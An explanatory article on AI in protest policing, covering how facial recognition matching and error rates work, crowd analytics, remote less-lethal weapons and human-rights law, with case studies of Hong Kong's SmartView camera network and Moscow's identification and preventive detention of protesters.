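# AI in crowd control and protest policing around the world

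## How the technology works and where it errs

Police and security forces use three kinds of artificial intelligence on demonstrations: software that recognises faces, software that measures or forecasts crowds, and weapons aimed remotely or by computer, most of which are meant to disperse people without killing them. Facial recognition is the best documented of the three, and a case from Moscow illustrates how police use it. On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of an activist who was facing prison for attending protests. Police found pictures of the ride on the messaging service Telegram, and a week later officers arrested him in the metro. He said they told him that the cameras there had recognised him. A court fined him for failing to announce a one-man demonstration. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated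 his right to private life and his freedom of expression.

The police in that case wanted to know who the man in the pictures was and where he was now. Facial recognition can help answer both questions, using much the same steps for each.

### From a face to a match

Facial recognition software detects a face in a picture, then crops and straightens it. A neural network converts the straightened image into a list of numbers called a template. Engineers train the network on large collections of labelled photographs to produce similar templates for pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for pictures of different people. The software then compares the new template with stored ones and gives each pair a similarity score.

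A similarity score is meaningful only within the program that produced it. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a slide lecture from the US standards agency NIST, uses the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One company's software scores the pair at 6,803.72 and another's at 0.4118, and both scores indicate a strong match. Somebody therefore has to set a match threshold for each program, which is the minimum score at which it reports a match. Lowering the threshold finds more wanted people but also produces more false matches, so setting it is a policy choice as well as a technical one.

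Police sometimes choose a facial recognition match threshold based on tests of different software. Essex Police announced that it would set its live system "at 0.6 or above" to keep error rates fair across groups, but that figure came from tests of NEC's software, and Essex was using Corsight's, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

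In the last step, a person compares the two pictures and decides whether the software is right. Police forces rely heavily on this check.

### Live, retrospective and officer-initiated use

Live facial recognition scans the faces of people passing a camera and compares them within seconds with a watchlist that police have drawn up beforehand. Officers must be close enough to stop anyone who matches. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using it, according to POST, the UK Parliament's research office. British police scanned 8.6 million faces this way in 2025, up from 4.7 million in 2024 (Wilding, 2026, *The rise of facial recognition policing*).

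Retrospective facial recognition compares faces in footage of a past event with a large collection of photographs of named people. The footage can come from a bystander's phone or social media as well as from police cameras. In Britain the main collection of photographs is the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on that system, it holds about 19 million custody images, which are photographs that police take of people they detain, and is searched about 25,000 times a month. Forces also search the passport and immigration databases, according to Wilding, and they have kept most custody images whether or not a conviction followed. Someone arrested at a march and released without charge may therefore stay searchable for years.

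In officer-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs one person, usually with a phone, and searches a database on the spot. The officer must be close to the person and connected to the database. At a demonstration, police can use this to identify people one by one without arresting them.

### How accurate it is

Among recent public tests, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) comes closest to the conditions of a protest. The laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, used 2022 video of 401 volunteers making nearly 4,000 passes through shopping crowds in London and Cardiff. It ran the software against 180,000 faces, then calculated the error rate for a watchlist of 18,000 by assuming that a list one tenth as long gives one tenth as many false matches.

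| Match threshold | Share of listed people found | False matches with 18,000 faces on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 1 in 830 passes |
| 50 | 92% | 1 in 1,900 passes |
| 55 | 89% | 1 in 5,700 passes |
| 60 | 87% | 1 in 20,000 passes |

These are good results, but the false match rates are based on small numbers. The rate at threshold 55 comes from seven false matches, all involving the same three volunteers. People who resemble a face on the list will tend to trigger the system repeatedly.

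The same small numbers make it hard to judge whether the software treats groups alike. At threshold 55, the laboratory called it equitable because the differences between groups were not statistically significant, but noted that there were too few false matches to reveal a difference. At threshold 50, with the full list of 180,000, Black women set off false matches on 2.67% of passes and white volunteers on none. For a watchlist of 18,000, the rate for Black women works out at roughly 1 in 375, more than twice the limit of 1 in 1,000 suggested by the College of Policing, which writes guidance for British police. The share of listed people whom the system found varied less, from 86% of white men to 94% of Black men at threshold 55, and chance could explain that gap.

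The pattern is clearer in retrospective search. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the Cognitec software used in the Police National Database. The software ranked the right face first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people who were in the test collection. When the person was not in the collection and the threshold was 0.8, the software wrongly returned somebody in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated the false matches but also some true ones, and the system then found 87% of Black subjects and 98% of Asian subjects. The Home Office has since bought different software, from Idemia. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of its tests, the new software has settings with no significant variation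 between groups.

Face recognition programs make false matches at different rates depending on race and sex. False matches come mainly from real similarity between faces, so they happen even with perfect photographs. Grother reports that one 2023 algorithm, comparing pairs of strangers from the same group, falsely matched Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons and Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* names training collections with too few faces from some groups as one likely cause of the uneven rates. Some Chinese algorithms do well on Chinese faces, which is consistent with this explanation.

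Missed matches depend far more on the picture. NIST gives the examples of too little light on dark skin and a camera not adjusted for very tall or short people, which captures their faces from above or below. Weather and place also matter. In the 2022 crowd video, the share of listed people found ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another in Piccadilly Circus. That range was slightly wider than the gap between white men and Black men. All the days were bright and sunny, and the volunteers had agreed not to look down at their phones. Results would probably be worse for a march on a wet November evening, though these tests did not measure how much worse.

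Steep angles protect people from facial recognition less than they used to. Grother put his own 2004 portrait in a collection with 12 million other people and had ten algorithms search for it in 2026. Photographs taken in full profile, in shadow and with the head pitched by 55 degrees all returned the portrait in first place with a high score. But missed matches and false matches both increase as a head turns away from the camera, and very small, coarse face images can produce high scores for pairs of strangers. A poor picture may therefore lead police to the wrong person or to no one. NIST lists distance, old cameras, compression and motion blur among the difficulties of video, though a video offers many frames to choose from. NIST says its 2024 video evaluation includes outdoor scenes, ranges beyond 300 metres and cameras looking steeply down from raised platforms, conditions that police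 also meet at large marches.

There is less evidence on masks. In July 2020 NIST digitally added medical masks to portrait photographs and tested 89 algorithms written before the pandemic. The best of them failed to match about 5% of masked faces to the same person's unmasked photograph, against 0.3% without masks, and others failed on as many as half. Masks that covered more of the nose caused more errors. Within months some companies had adapted their software and cut their errors up to tenfold. Sunglasses alone did not stop algorithms dating from about 2023 from finding Grother's portrait. These results all come from still photographs, and the National Physical Laboratory did not report separate results for masked faces in either of its tests. A medical mask is probably no longer a reliable disguise against good software with a good picture. There is little public data on whether a scarf,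 hood and goggles would work in a moving crowd.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical march of 50,000 people, each person passes a live camera once, and ten of the marchers are on the watchlist. The system finds 90% of the people on the watchlist and makes one false match per 6,000 other faces. These numbers are illustrative but close to the Corsight results at threshold 55.

The system correctly flags 9 of the 10 wanted people. It also wrongly flags about 8 of the other 49,990 marchers (49,990 ÷ 6,000). Although the software is wrong about only one innocent person in 6,000, each alert has only a roughly even chance of pointing to the right person because the crowd contains so many more innocent people than wanted ones.

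If the police lower the threshold so that the system makes one false match per 1,000 faces, it wrongly flags about 50 marchers. If it still finds 9 wanted people, only about 15% of its alerts are right. In the Corsight test, a change of about this size raised the share of people found from 89% to 94%. In a group of ten, that is half a person more on average, in exchange for about 42 more false matches.

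The share of alerts that are correct depends on how many wanted people are in the march. At the stricter threshold, a march with 100 wanted people in it would produce 90 true alerts and 8 false ones, while a march with none would produce only the 8 false ones. The case for scanning a march therefore depends heavily on whether police have good reason to think that people on the watchlist will come. A shorter watchlist would also reduce errors. By the laboratory's rule, cutting the list to a tenth of its size would reduce the false matches from 8 to about 1 without lowering the share of listed people found. The error rates apply to each pass in front of a camera, so a route with four cameras gives the system four chances to be wrong about each person.

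Average error rates also hide differences in who gets stopped. At threshold 50, with 18,000 faces on the watchlist, the Corsight figures imply about 27 false matches among 10,000 Black women and none among 10,000 white marchers. The first number is very uncertain, and the true rate for white marchers is surely not exactly zero, but the disparity is in the same direction as in the tests above.

Police can avoid many of these false matches by setting the threshold high. London's Metropolitan Police, which uses NEC's software, reports far fewer in operation than the example would suggest.

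### Searching for someone who is not there

In a retrospective search, the person in the footage may not be in the database, because many people at a demonstration have never been arrested and have no custody image. The results for them depend on how the police have set up the search.

Without a threshold, the software ranks every face in the database by similarity and returns the closest matches, perhaps eight faces. It does this even when the person is not in the database, and Grother puts the false alarm rate of those searches at 100%.

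A threshold reduces false matches, but they become more likely as the database grows. If each comparison between two strangers has a small chance *f* of producing a false match, then a search for an absent person against *N* faces produces at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, which is close to *N* × *f* as long as that product stays well below one. Grother gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and software that confuses two strangers once in a million comparisons. Each honest visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match, so 10,000 visitors a day would produce about five. With 19 million custody images, the same software would produce an average of 19 false matches per search for an absent person. Real systems do better because their owners raise the threshold as the database grows, which causes more misses, and because some algorithms keep the error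 rate roughly constant with size. Still, the Cognitec test shows the effect with just 180,000 images. At a threshold of 0.7, a third of searches for absent people returned somebody, and for Black women it was 72%.

An operator can also cause the problem by lowering the match threshold. Grother describes how a user of Clearview AI, which searches photographs gathered from the internet, may find nothing at a high threshold and can then lower it and get two "leads". Wilding found that British police forces lobbied to use lower settings on the Police National Database because they wanted more possible matches, even though they knew these settings produced more biased results. They argued that a human would make the final decision.

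The person who checks a match is worse than the software at comparing strangers' faces. Grother adds that people do especially badly when they are tired, hurried, untrained or looking at faces from an ethnic group they seldom see. The checker can, however, consider information from outside the photograph, such as an alibi, or spot a small feature that rules a person out. The Home Office treats a match as intelligence rather than evidence, and requires an operator and then an investigating officer to look for corroboration.

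The safeguard sometimes fails. In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary more than 100 miles away. He spent ten hours in a cell, and the officers who questioned him laughed at how little he resembled the suspect. His picture was in the database because police had once mistaken him for a suspect after somebody attacked him on a night out. South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom officers had arrested although he was 32nd on the list of suggested faces. The United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests by March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The two British cases began with a burglary and a stalking complaint rather than a protest, but searches from protest footage use the same database and checks. How often these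 searches go wrong is unknown because people do not always learn why the police came to them.

### Crowd software and remote weapons

Crowd analytics can work without identifying anyone. In one common method, engineers train a neural network on images in which people have marked every head. The network then estimates how densely people stand in each part of a new image, and adding up the parts gives the count. Software can also track movement from frame to frame to measure speed and direction, which lets it warn of a crush or flag someone who falls. Protest forecasting uses data such as social media posts and records of past events to predict when or where a protest will be held, or who will hold it. Authorities usually justify counting crowds on safety grounds, a serious reason because crushes kill people. The main objection is that a software change can later add facial recognition to a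 camera installed for counting.

Less-lethal weapons such as tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped rounds can still kill or maim. The systems that deliver them differ in how much a person does. With an ordinary launcher, an officer aims and fires on the spot. With a remote-controlled weapon, such as the drones from which Israeli forces have dropped tear gas on crowds, a distant person does both while watching a video feed. In other systems, software detects and follows a target and holds the aim, and a person only approves the shot. In a fully automated weapon, the software also fires. The systems that need only a person's approval are the hardest to judge, because an operator with two seconds to decide has little real control. Distance keeps officers safe, and an officer who is not afraid may have less reason to shoot. But it also makes force easier to use and limits the operator to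 what the camera shows.

### The legal yardstick

Article 21 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that most states have joined, protects the right of peaceful assembly. States may restrict this right, and human rights bodies judge restrictions by the proportionality test. A restriction must have a basis in law and serve a legitimate aim, such as protecting public safety or the rights of others. It must also be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would achieve the aim, and its harms must not outweigh its benefits.

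Error rates matter for the last two conditions. A short watchlist of people wanted for violence, used at a march police have reason to think they will attend, has a much stronger case for meeting them than a long list of former protesters. But accuracy alone cannot settle the question, because even perfect software would scan the 49,990 people in the worked example whom nobody is looking for.

The UN Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, explained how the treaty applies to demonstrations in General Comment 37 (2020). The comment does not bind states as the treaty does, but courts and UN bodies treat it as an authoritative reading. The committee holds that people keep their right to privacy when they assemble in public, and it names facial recognition as a technology that can violate that right. It accepts that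 surveillance can detect threats of violence, and asks for independent oversight of decisions to collect, share or keep data on participants.

The committee says that covering one's face may be part of a protest's message or a protection against reprisals and surveillance, and does not by itself show violent intent. It says authorities should let participants stay anonymous unless their conduct gives reasonable grounds for arrest or there is a similarly compelling reason. Police commonly object that masks shield the few people who come to do damage. Under the comment, police should act on what those individuals do. This is difficult to reconcile with live scanning of a whole march, which checks everyone before there is any suspicion.

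The committee says police must never use fully autonomous systems that can apply lethal force to an assembly without meaningful human intervention. The ban does not clearly cover an automated launcher of less-lethal rounds, but such a launcher would still have to meet the ordinary rules on force, including necessity and proportionality. The committee also says police may use tear gas and other weapons that affect a wide area only as a last resort, after warning people and giving them time to leave.

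## Hong Kong: the 2019 protests and the camera network built afterwards

Hong Kong is a Chinese territory with its own courts and police. Mass protests began there in June 2019 over a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China, and grew into a movement for democracy. Organisers estimated that nearly two million people marched on 16 June, while police estimated 338,000. Many marchers believed that cameras were identifying their faces, though nobody has shown that this happened. Hong Kong's police switched on facial recognition across their camera network in November 2026, by which time there was very little protest.

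### What the police had in 2019

The Japan Times reported in October 2019 that Hong Kong police had had access to facial recognition software from iOmniscient, a Sydney company, for at least three years, and that the company's engineers had trained dozens of officers. The software could compare faces and number plates in camera footage with a police database and pick suspects out of a crowd. The newspaper's anonymous sources did not know whether police were using it on the protests. Their most specific account was of a training session, held after the protests began, at which officers asked how to read number plates automatically from dashboard cameras.

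In June 2019 Patrick Nip, the secretary for constitutional and mainland affairs, said that no government department had bought or developed CCTV with automated facial recognition, or used the technology with its CCTV.

The report and the denial could both be true. iOmniscient also sells its software for managing traffic and finding lost children, so police may have had the face-matching function without connecting it to any street camera. Nip's statement about CCTV systems also did not clearly rule out later searches of protesters' photographs. Police did not answer the newspaper's questions, and the company declined to comment. Stuart Hargreaves, a law professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong who studies surveillance, told the paper, "The truth is we simply do not know." Nobody has since confirmed that police used the software against protesters.

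The number of arrests does not show whether police used facial recognition either. Police arrested more than 10,000 people over the demonstrations, according to Biometric Update's *Hong Kong to increase the number of facial recognition cameras*, but most of what they are known to have done did not require the software. In November 2019 they surrounded the Polytechnic University and arrested more than a thousand people in and around it. Police also received ordinary camera footage. The Leisure and Cultural Services Department told lawmaker Charles Mok that it had sent them recordings from its cameras seven times since the protests began. Some of the cameras outside its buildings were Hikvision models capable of facial recognition, but that function was switched off.

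### Masks, lasers and lampposts

Protesters acted as though the cameras could recognise them. They wore masks, opened umbrellas to hide people who were breaking things, and smashed CCTV cameras. They also shone laser pointers at lenses and police lines, and in August 2019 police arrested a student leader, Keith Fong, for buying ten of the pointers. Bonnie Leung, a former leader of the Civil Human Rights Front, which organised the largest marches, told The Japan Times that people were afraid of the cameras and wore masks because of police surveillance. Masks also protected people from tear gas and from recognition by employers or relatives, so their use does not reliably show how many people feared recognition software in particular.

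Protesters attacked Hong Kong's smart lampposts over what they might contain. The government had begun installing these street lights, which had sensors and cameras, and said they were for collecting traffic and weather data. It denied that they had facial recognition. In August 2019 protesters sawed one down in Kwun Tong district. They found no facial recognition inside, but found a Bluetooth beacon, a small transmitter that signals its location to nearby phones, made by a local firm called TickTack Technology. Demonstrators then published personal details of some of TickTack's founders, and the company left the lamppost programme.

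Police officers were frequent targets of doxing, the publishing of someone's details online to invite harassment. Some responded by removing their identification numbers and wearing masks. Face-matching was also tried on the police. A protester named Colin Cheung told The New York Times in July 2019 that he had tried a tool for identifying officers from photographs online, then abandoned it. By that autumn both protesters and police were hiding their faces, and the government moved to ban protesters from doing so.

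### The mask ban and the courts

On 4 October 2019 the chief executive, Carrie Lam, banned face coverings at public gatherings under a 1922 emergency law that no government had invoked for more than half a century. The ban covered unlawful and unauthorised assemblies, as well as meetings and marches that police had approved. The maximum penalty was a year in prison. A separate clause let officers order anyone in a public place to uncover their face for an identity check. The ban had exceptions for health, religion and work, and demonstrators kept handing out masks at rallies with the advice to take one "if you aren't feeling well". The Japan Times reported in October that police had arrested nearly 100 people under the ban.

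The government justified the mask ban mainly by arguing that anonymity emboldened people to break the law and that masks made it harder to identify and prosecute them afterwards. Opposition lawmakers challenged the ban in *Leung Kwok Hung v Secretary for Justice*, and the three courts that heard the case each reached a different conclusion about which gatherings it could lawfully cover.

| Court and date | Could the government use the emergency law this way? | Where was the ban valid? |
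|---|---|---|
| Court of First Instance, November 2019 | No, not on the ground of "public danger" | Unlawful assemblies only |
| Court of Appeal, April 2020 | Yes | Unlawful and unauthorised assemblies |
| Court of Final Appeal, December 2020 | Yes | All gatherings covered, including lawful marches |

The lower courts accepted that the government's aims were legitimate but found the ban broader than necessary, because it also covered peaceful people at lawful events who had good reasons to stay anonymous. The five judges of the Court of Final Appeal unanimously gave more weight to the fact that lawful marches had repeatedly turned violent, and considered a ban at such marches a reasonable preventive step. They thought the burden on peaceful marchers was limited because anyone could still march with their face uncovered. The lower courts also struck down the police power to order people to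 unmask, and the final appeal did not revive it.

The main question is whether losing anonymity seriously harms a peaceful marcher. Without facial recognition, marchers who show their faces are mostly exposed to the people nearby and the press. Once police can search footage by face, showing one's face can create a lasting record of attendance. The judges were ruling on a city whose government said it had no such system. Their conclusion is also in some tension with the passage on face coverings in General Comment 37, which the UN Human Rights Committee had published five months earlier.

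By then the ruling had little immediate effect. Because of the Covid pandemic, the government was requiring everyone to wear a mask in public.

### Why protest stopped

The pandemic emptied the streets first. From March 2020 the government limited public gatherings to four people, and police refused permission for marches on health grounds. On 30 June 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law with penalties of up to life in prison for secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces. In January 2021 police arrested more than 50 opposition politicians and activists over an unofficial primary election, and courts later jailed 45 people for between four and ten years. The Civil Human Rights Front disbanded in August 2021. Prosecutors charged close to 3,000 of those arrested over the 2019 protests. In 2024 the city passed a second security law.

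The order of events makes it hard to separate the effects of the pandemic and the law on protests in 2020 and 2021, but mass marches did not return after the limits on gatherings ended in December 2022. In March 2023 police allowed a protest against a land reclamation and waste project, the first authorised march in about three years. They capped it at 100 people, who had to wear numbered tags and walk inside a moving cordon, controls to which facial recognition would have added very little.

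The police camera programme began only in 2024, so it cannot explain any of this decline. If it has any effect on protest, it would make protest harder to restart.

### SmartView

Under SmartView, police install cameras in public places and link them with cameras belonging to other bodies. The Hong Kong Police Force's *SmartView* page lists national security first among the programme's purposes, followed by preventing crime, detecting crime, and public order, which includes crowd control at public events. The cameras are mounted on lampposts, including smart lampposts, and on government buildings and police vehicles. The protesters of 2019 had no evidence for their suspicion about what the smart lampposts contained, but police later used smart lampposts for surveillance.

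In February 2024 Raymond Siu, then police commissioner, was already calling the planned 2,000 new cameras insufficient and would not rule out facial recognition, according to Hong Kong Free Press's *2000 new CCTV cameras not enough says Hong Kong police chief* (2024). That July the security minister, Chris Tang, defended facial recognition with the example of robberies. The Star's *Hong Kong police surveillance cameras in public places will have facial recognition* (2024) quotes him as saying that officers had to go through footage camera by camera, which could take hours, and that AI could identify the culprit instantly.

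In July 2025, police said they hoped to start using facial recognition on CCTV by the end of the year, once the computing systems behind the cameras were ready, the public broadcaster RTHK reported in *Police eye year-end facial recognition use in CCTVs* (2025). They had not started by February 2026, when Siu's successor, Joe Chow, said he hoped to do so "this year or the next", according to RTHK's *Police hope to adopt CCTV facial recognition this year* (2026). Chow said the force had the technical capacity but was still working on the legal framework, training and public acceptance, according to The Standard, a local English-language paper.

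| Date | Cameras | Cases and arrests that police credit to the cameras | Expected start of facial recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 2,000 planned | none yet | not ruled out |
| October 2025 | over 3,000 by mid-2025 | over 400 cases, 787 arrests | end of 2025 |
| February 2026 | about 11,000 at the end of 2025: 5,000 police, 6,000 from other departments | about 750 cases, 1,300 arrests | 2026 or 2027 |
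| November 2026 | over 10,000 police cameras, plus linked ones | 2,192 cases, 2,831 arrests | started on 16 November |
| 2028 (target) | 60,000 | | |

Counts of the cameras differ, partly because some include feeds from other bodies. In November 2026 Agence France-Presse (AFP) still gave a figure of more than 5,000 installed cameras, while police gave more than 10,000, according to The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* (2026). The AFP figure is probably the older total for the first phase. Expanding the network to 60,000 cameras would cost HK$4 billion, roughly US$500 million, according to a Hong Kong Free Press story reposted by Information for Practice as *Hong Kong police may add facial recognition to CCTV cameras this year*. With 60,000 cameras, the network would have about eight per thousand residents, compared with 168 per thousand in Chongqing,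 the most watched city on the mainland, according to one 2019 estimate. But Chow has confirmed that he aims for mainland density and regards 60,000 as an initial stage.

The number of cases in which police say the cameras helped rose by about 1,440 in the first ten months of 2026. Hong Kong records roughly 90,000 crimes a year, so by their count the cameras had some part in about 2% of them. That is a real contribution, but "helped" may mean anything from decisive footage to a minor lead, and police have not published a comparison with districts that have few cameras. The totals also do not show how many cases concerned protest or national security.

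Until November 2026 the AI in the system handled mainly vehicles and crowds. Sixty patrol cars were due to start reading number plates at the end of July 2025. By October 2025 the cameras were also using AI to monitor crowds, according to The Star's *HK to install surveillance cameras with AI facial recognition* (2025). A government paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2026) proposed more software to manage crowds and identify wanted people early. Reports that the metro's cameras would feed mainland China's Sharp Eyes surveillance project probably come from a confusion of names, because SmartView's Chinese name also means "sharp eyes". According to the police page, the metro's feeds go into SmartView.

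### Facial recognition since November 2026

Police activated facial recognition on 16 November 2026. Chow called it a "guarantee for law-abiding citizens", according to Noovo Info's *Hong Kong active la reconnaissance faciale par IA sur son réseau* (2026), which carries the Agence France-Presse report in French. The fullest account of how the system works is the anoni.net community's *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026), a privacy project's digest of local press reports. Officers can use facial recognition live or on recorded footage from chosen cameras and times. In an October trial, police found a missing person in their eighties within an hour and a half of the person being reported missing.

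Reports disagree on whether live matching runs around the clock. Hong Kong Free Press quoted a senior superintendent as saying that it would not, and that an officer of at least inspector rank must approve each use. Other papers quoted the same officer as saying that it can run 24 hours a day. Both are probably right, in that police do not routinely run matching on all cameras but can run it continuously once an officer approves a search. Police also lack the computing power to run it on every camera at once.

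Watchlist length matters even more on a network this size than at a single march. Suppose a thousand cameras each see 5,000 faces a day, and the software makes false matches at the same rate as Corsight's at threshold 55. A search for one missing person would produce a false alert about once every three weeks, while a standing list of 10,000 people would produce nearly 500 a day. Outsiders cannot check whether the software in SmartView is better or worse than Corsight's. Chow has said that police can cope with disguises and will not publish technical details, according to Sing Tao Daily's *警務處處長周一鳴* (2026).

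The storage rules may matter more than the alerts to anyone thinking of joining a march. Police told the state-run Global Times that they keep footage for no more than 31 days and facial recognition data for up to 180 days (Zhao, 2026, *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*). It is unclear whether the facial recognition data includes only matches for people police were already looking for, or a template of every face that an active camera captures. If it includes every face, an officer could take a name that came up in December and trace where that person had been since June. The police explanation fits this second reading better. They told Sing Tao that such data takes up little space and that some crimes come to light only six months or a year later, which is a reason to keep data on people who were not suspects at the time.

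Police say they will use the function only to investigate crimes and to find missing people at high risk. This could still cover protests, because taking part in a march that police have not cleared can be a crime in Hong Kong, punishable by up to five years in prison. Police could also use the function to investigate national security offences.

The safeguards police have described are internal: trained operators, a supervisor's approval, human review of each match, and logs that the force checks. General Comment 37 calls for independent oversight, and the city's Privacy Commissioner would be the natural candidate to provide it. According to the commissioner's general guidance on CCTV, the public does not normally expect facial identification and tracking, so their use needs strong justification. Yet an officer told the broadcaster i-CABLE that the commissioner saw "absolutely no problem"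 with the next extension, which will connect the cameras of shopping malls. The first four malls include two owned by public housing bodies. Mall owners will decide whether to tell shoppers that police can watch the feed. By 8 November, anoni.net had found no public statement from the commissioner.

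## Moscow: finding protesters in the metro

Moscow connected live facial recognition to its street cameras almost two years before the Hong Kong protests began. For a long time the Russian authorities avoided saying whether they used it on protesters. By 2023 police and judges were stating in writing that it had led officers to people who had attended rallies. The best known case dates from before these acknowledgments.

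### The Glukhin case

In August 2019 police arrested the activist Konstantin Kotov under a law that makes repeated breaches of the protest rules a crime. Eleven days later Nikolay Glukhin took a life-size cardboard figure of Kotov on the metro, with a banner about the five-year sentence Kotov faced. Russian law lets one person demonstrate without notifying the authorities, unless the person uses a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court decided that the figure was such an object because it had a prop to hold it up.

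The European Court of Human Rights, in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), reconstructed the investigation largely from police reports.

| Date in 2019 | What happened | Possible role of facial recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 23 August | Glukhin rides the metro; pictures and a video appear on a public Telegram channel | none |
| 24 August | The metro police's anti-extremism unit reports finding a picture; it takes screenshots and obtains footage from two stations | none needed |
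| 26 August | The unit reports that it has identified Glukhin and found his address | alleged search using the Telegram pictures |
| 30 August | By his account, officers go to his home at about 10 a.m.; they arrest him in the metro an hour later | alleged live match on metro cameras |
| 2 September | The unit asks for footage from 22 cameras at a third station | none needed |
| 23 September | A court fines him 20,000 roubles (about €283), relying on screenshots from Telegram and the metro cameras | none |

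The documents prove that police collected pictures of Glukhin and used them against him. Nobody produced a record of software comparing his face with other images, but the European judges accepted that police had used facial recognition twice, first to learn his name and then to find him.

The evidence for the first use is fairly good. The Telegram pictures did not include his name, yet police identified him in less than two days and described their method only as "operational-search activities". The judges asked the Russian government whether police had used facial recognition, and it did not answer. They also relied on many similar cases collected by OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political repression and gives legal aid. However, an officer or an informant might have recognised him instead.

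The second use is harder to establish. The only direct evidence is Glukhin's account that the arresting officers said they had found him with the metro cameras. The government defended the arrest by citing a decree that requires metro cameras to detect "target persons", and the judges read this as an implicit admission. But police already had his address, so they could have followed him from home or traced him in some other way. The government also said that he was not on any wanted list, which a live match would seem to require. Later cases suggest how the cameras could have matched him anyway, because police came to use a separate list of people who had attended rallies.

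The judges inferred from circumstantial evidence that police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require police to record its use or tell the person concerned. If the judges had required documentary proof, no one in Glukhin's position could have won. In the commentary *Glukhin v. Russia*, Cristina Cocito (2024) counts this inference among the ruling's main strengths.

### Cameras, software and suppliers

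In September 2017 Moscow connected more than 3,000 cameras to live facial recognition, and in spring 2018 it added cameras in the metro. The football World Cup that summer served as a large trial. The head of the state defence company Rostec later said that about 500 cameras running software from NtechLab, a Russian firm that Rostec partly owned, had led to about 180 detentions in several cities.

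The authorities presented the system as a tool against crime. Police told the newspaper Vedomosti that 1,000 cameras in residential courtyards had helped them catch 90 people since August 2017, and that the metro cameras caught up to ten criminals a month, according to The Moscow Times (2019). The same trials had led to 152 detentions at public events since March 2018. The figures do not show how many of those events were protests.

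Estimates of how many Moscow cameras later had facial recognition differ widely. The European judges wrote that all of the city's roughly 175,000 cameras had live facial recognition by September 2020, and that the city had more than 220,000 cameras by 2022. *Surveillance of the population*, by the EU's asylum agency, cites a 2024 report of about 230,000 cameras, with a third of them, or about 77,000, connected to facial recognition. The gap may exist because the higher figure includes all cameras that could feed the software, while the lower one includes only those that do.

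Several companies supply the software. Lena Masri's Reuters investigation *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent* found contracts from 2022 for programs by the Russian firms NtechLab, VisionLabs and Tevian and the Belarusian firm Synesis. The metro runs its own system, Sfera ("sphere"), which uses VisionLabs' technology, according to the city's transport department. VisionLabs said it was not aware of the metro using its software for anything except Face Pay, a voluntary system that lets passengers pay their fare by showing their face. NtechLab said the metro had stopped using its product by 2022 and that customers run the software themselves. The European Union imposed sanctions on NtechLab and Tevian in July 2023.

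According to the investigative outlet VSquare, leaked budget papers show that the Russian presidential administration planned to spend more than 80 million roubles a year on NtechLab software, in a project that included checking individuals for "destructive and/or disloyal behavior". The papers do not show what the administration did with the software.

### Identifying people after a rally

Until 2021 Moscow police mostly detained protesters in the street on the day of the protest. On 21 April 2021 thousands of people rallied for Alexei Navalny, the jailed opposition leader, and police in Moscow largely left them alone, but detentions began a few days later. OVD-Info, in *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022), counted at least 454 detentions across Russia in 2021 that were made after a protest had ended, 363 of them over the April rally. Amnesty International's *Russia*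 (2021) reported that police detained at least three journalists who had covered the rally.

Four days after the rally, Artem Pugachev, a student, woke to find police at the door of his dormitory room. In court, the judge played footage from an ordinary city camera. It showed people walking past and froze when Pugachev turned his face to the lens. The court sentenced him to ten days in jail for a repeat violation of the protest rules.

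Footage alone does not prove that police used facial recognition, and they rarely wrote that they had. OVD-Info found only six first-instance rulings from 2021 that mentioned any such technology. Some case files contained stronger evidence in the form of a camera image beside an identity photograph, with a similarity score printed underneath. The score for Dmitry Ivanov, who ran a student protest channel on Telegram, was 77.87%, although he was wearing a medical mask. The score measures how similar the two images are, not the probability that they show the same person. A lawyer at the digital rights group Roskomsvoboda said that no rule states how high the score must be before police may act on it.

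The identity photographs came mostly from passports and social cards, including expired ones, whereas Britain relies on custody images. Of the 164 people who told OVD-Info that police or courts had confronted them with footage of the April rally, only 37 had previously been detained over a protest. Russians must hold an internal passport from the age of 14, so even a first-time protester is almost certainly in the database.

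Searching a database of that size should also produce many false matches. Developers told OVD-Info that police could make a search much more accurate by limiting it to people whose phones or travel cards placed them near the rally. This was the developers' guess about police practice, and OVD-Info did not document a case of it.

Police pursued only a small share of the crowd. By the official count, which tends to be low, about 6,000 people attended the April rally in Moscow, and the courts received just over 180 cases in the following week. But the time limit for bringing a protest charge had risen to a year, so police could still charge other attendees months later.

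### Stopping people before a rally

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, police began using the metro cameras to detain people before they could protest. OVD-Info counted at least 141 such detentions that year. Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022* lists the few dates on which most of them took place.

| Date in 2022 | Occasion | Preventive detentions |
|---|---|---|
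| 9 May | Victory Day | 37 |
| 12 June | Russia Day | 43 |
| 22 August | Flag Day | 41 |
| 22 September | the day after President Putin announced a military draft | 9 |
| Other dates | | 11 |

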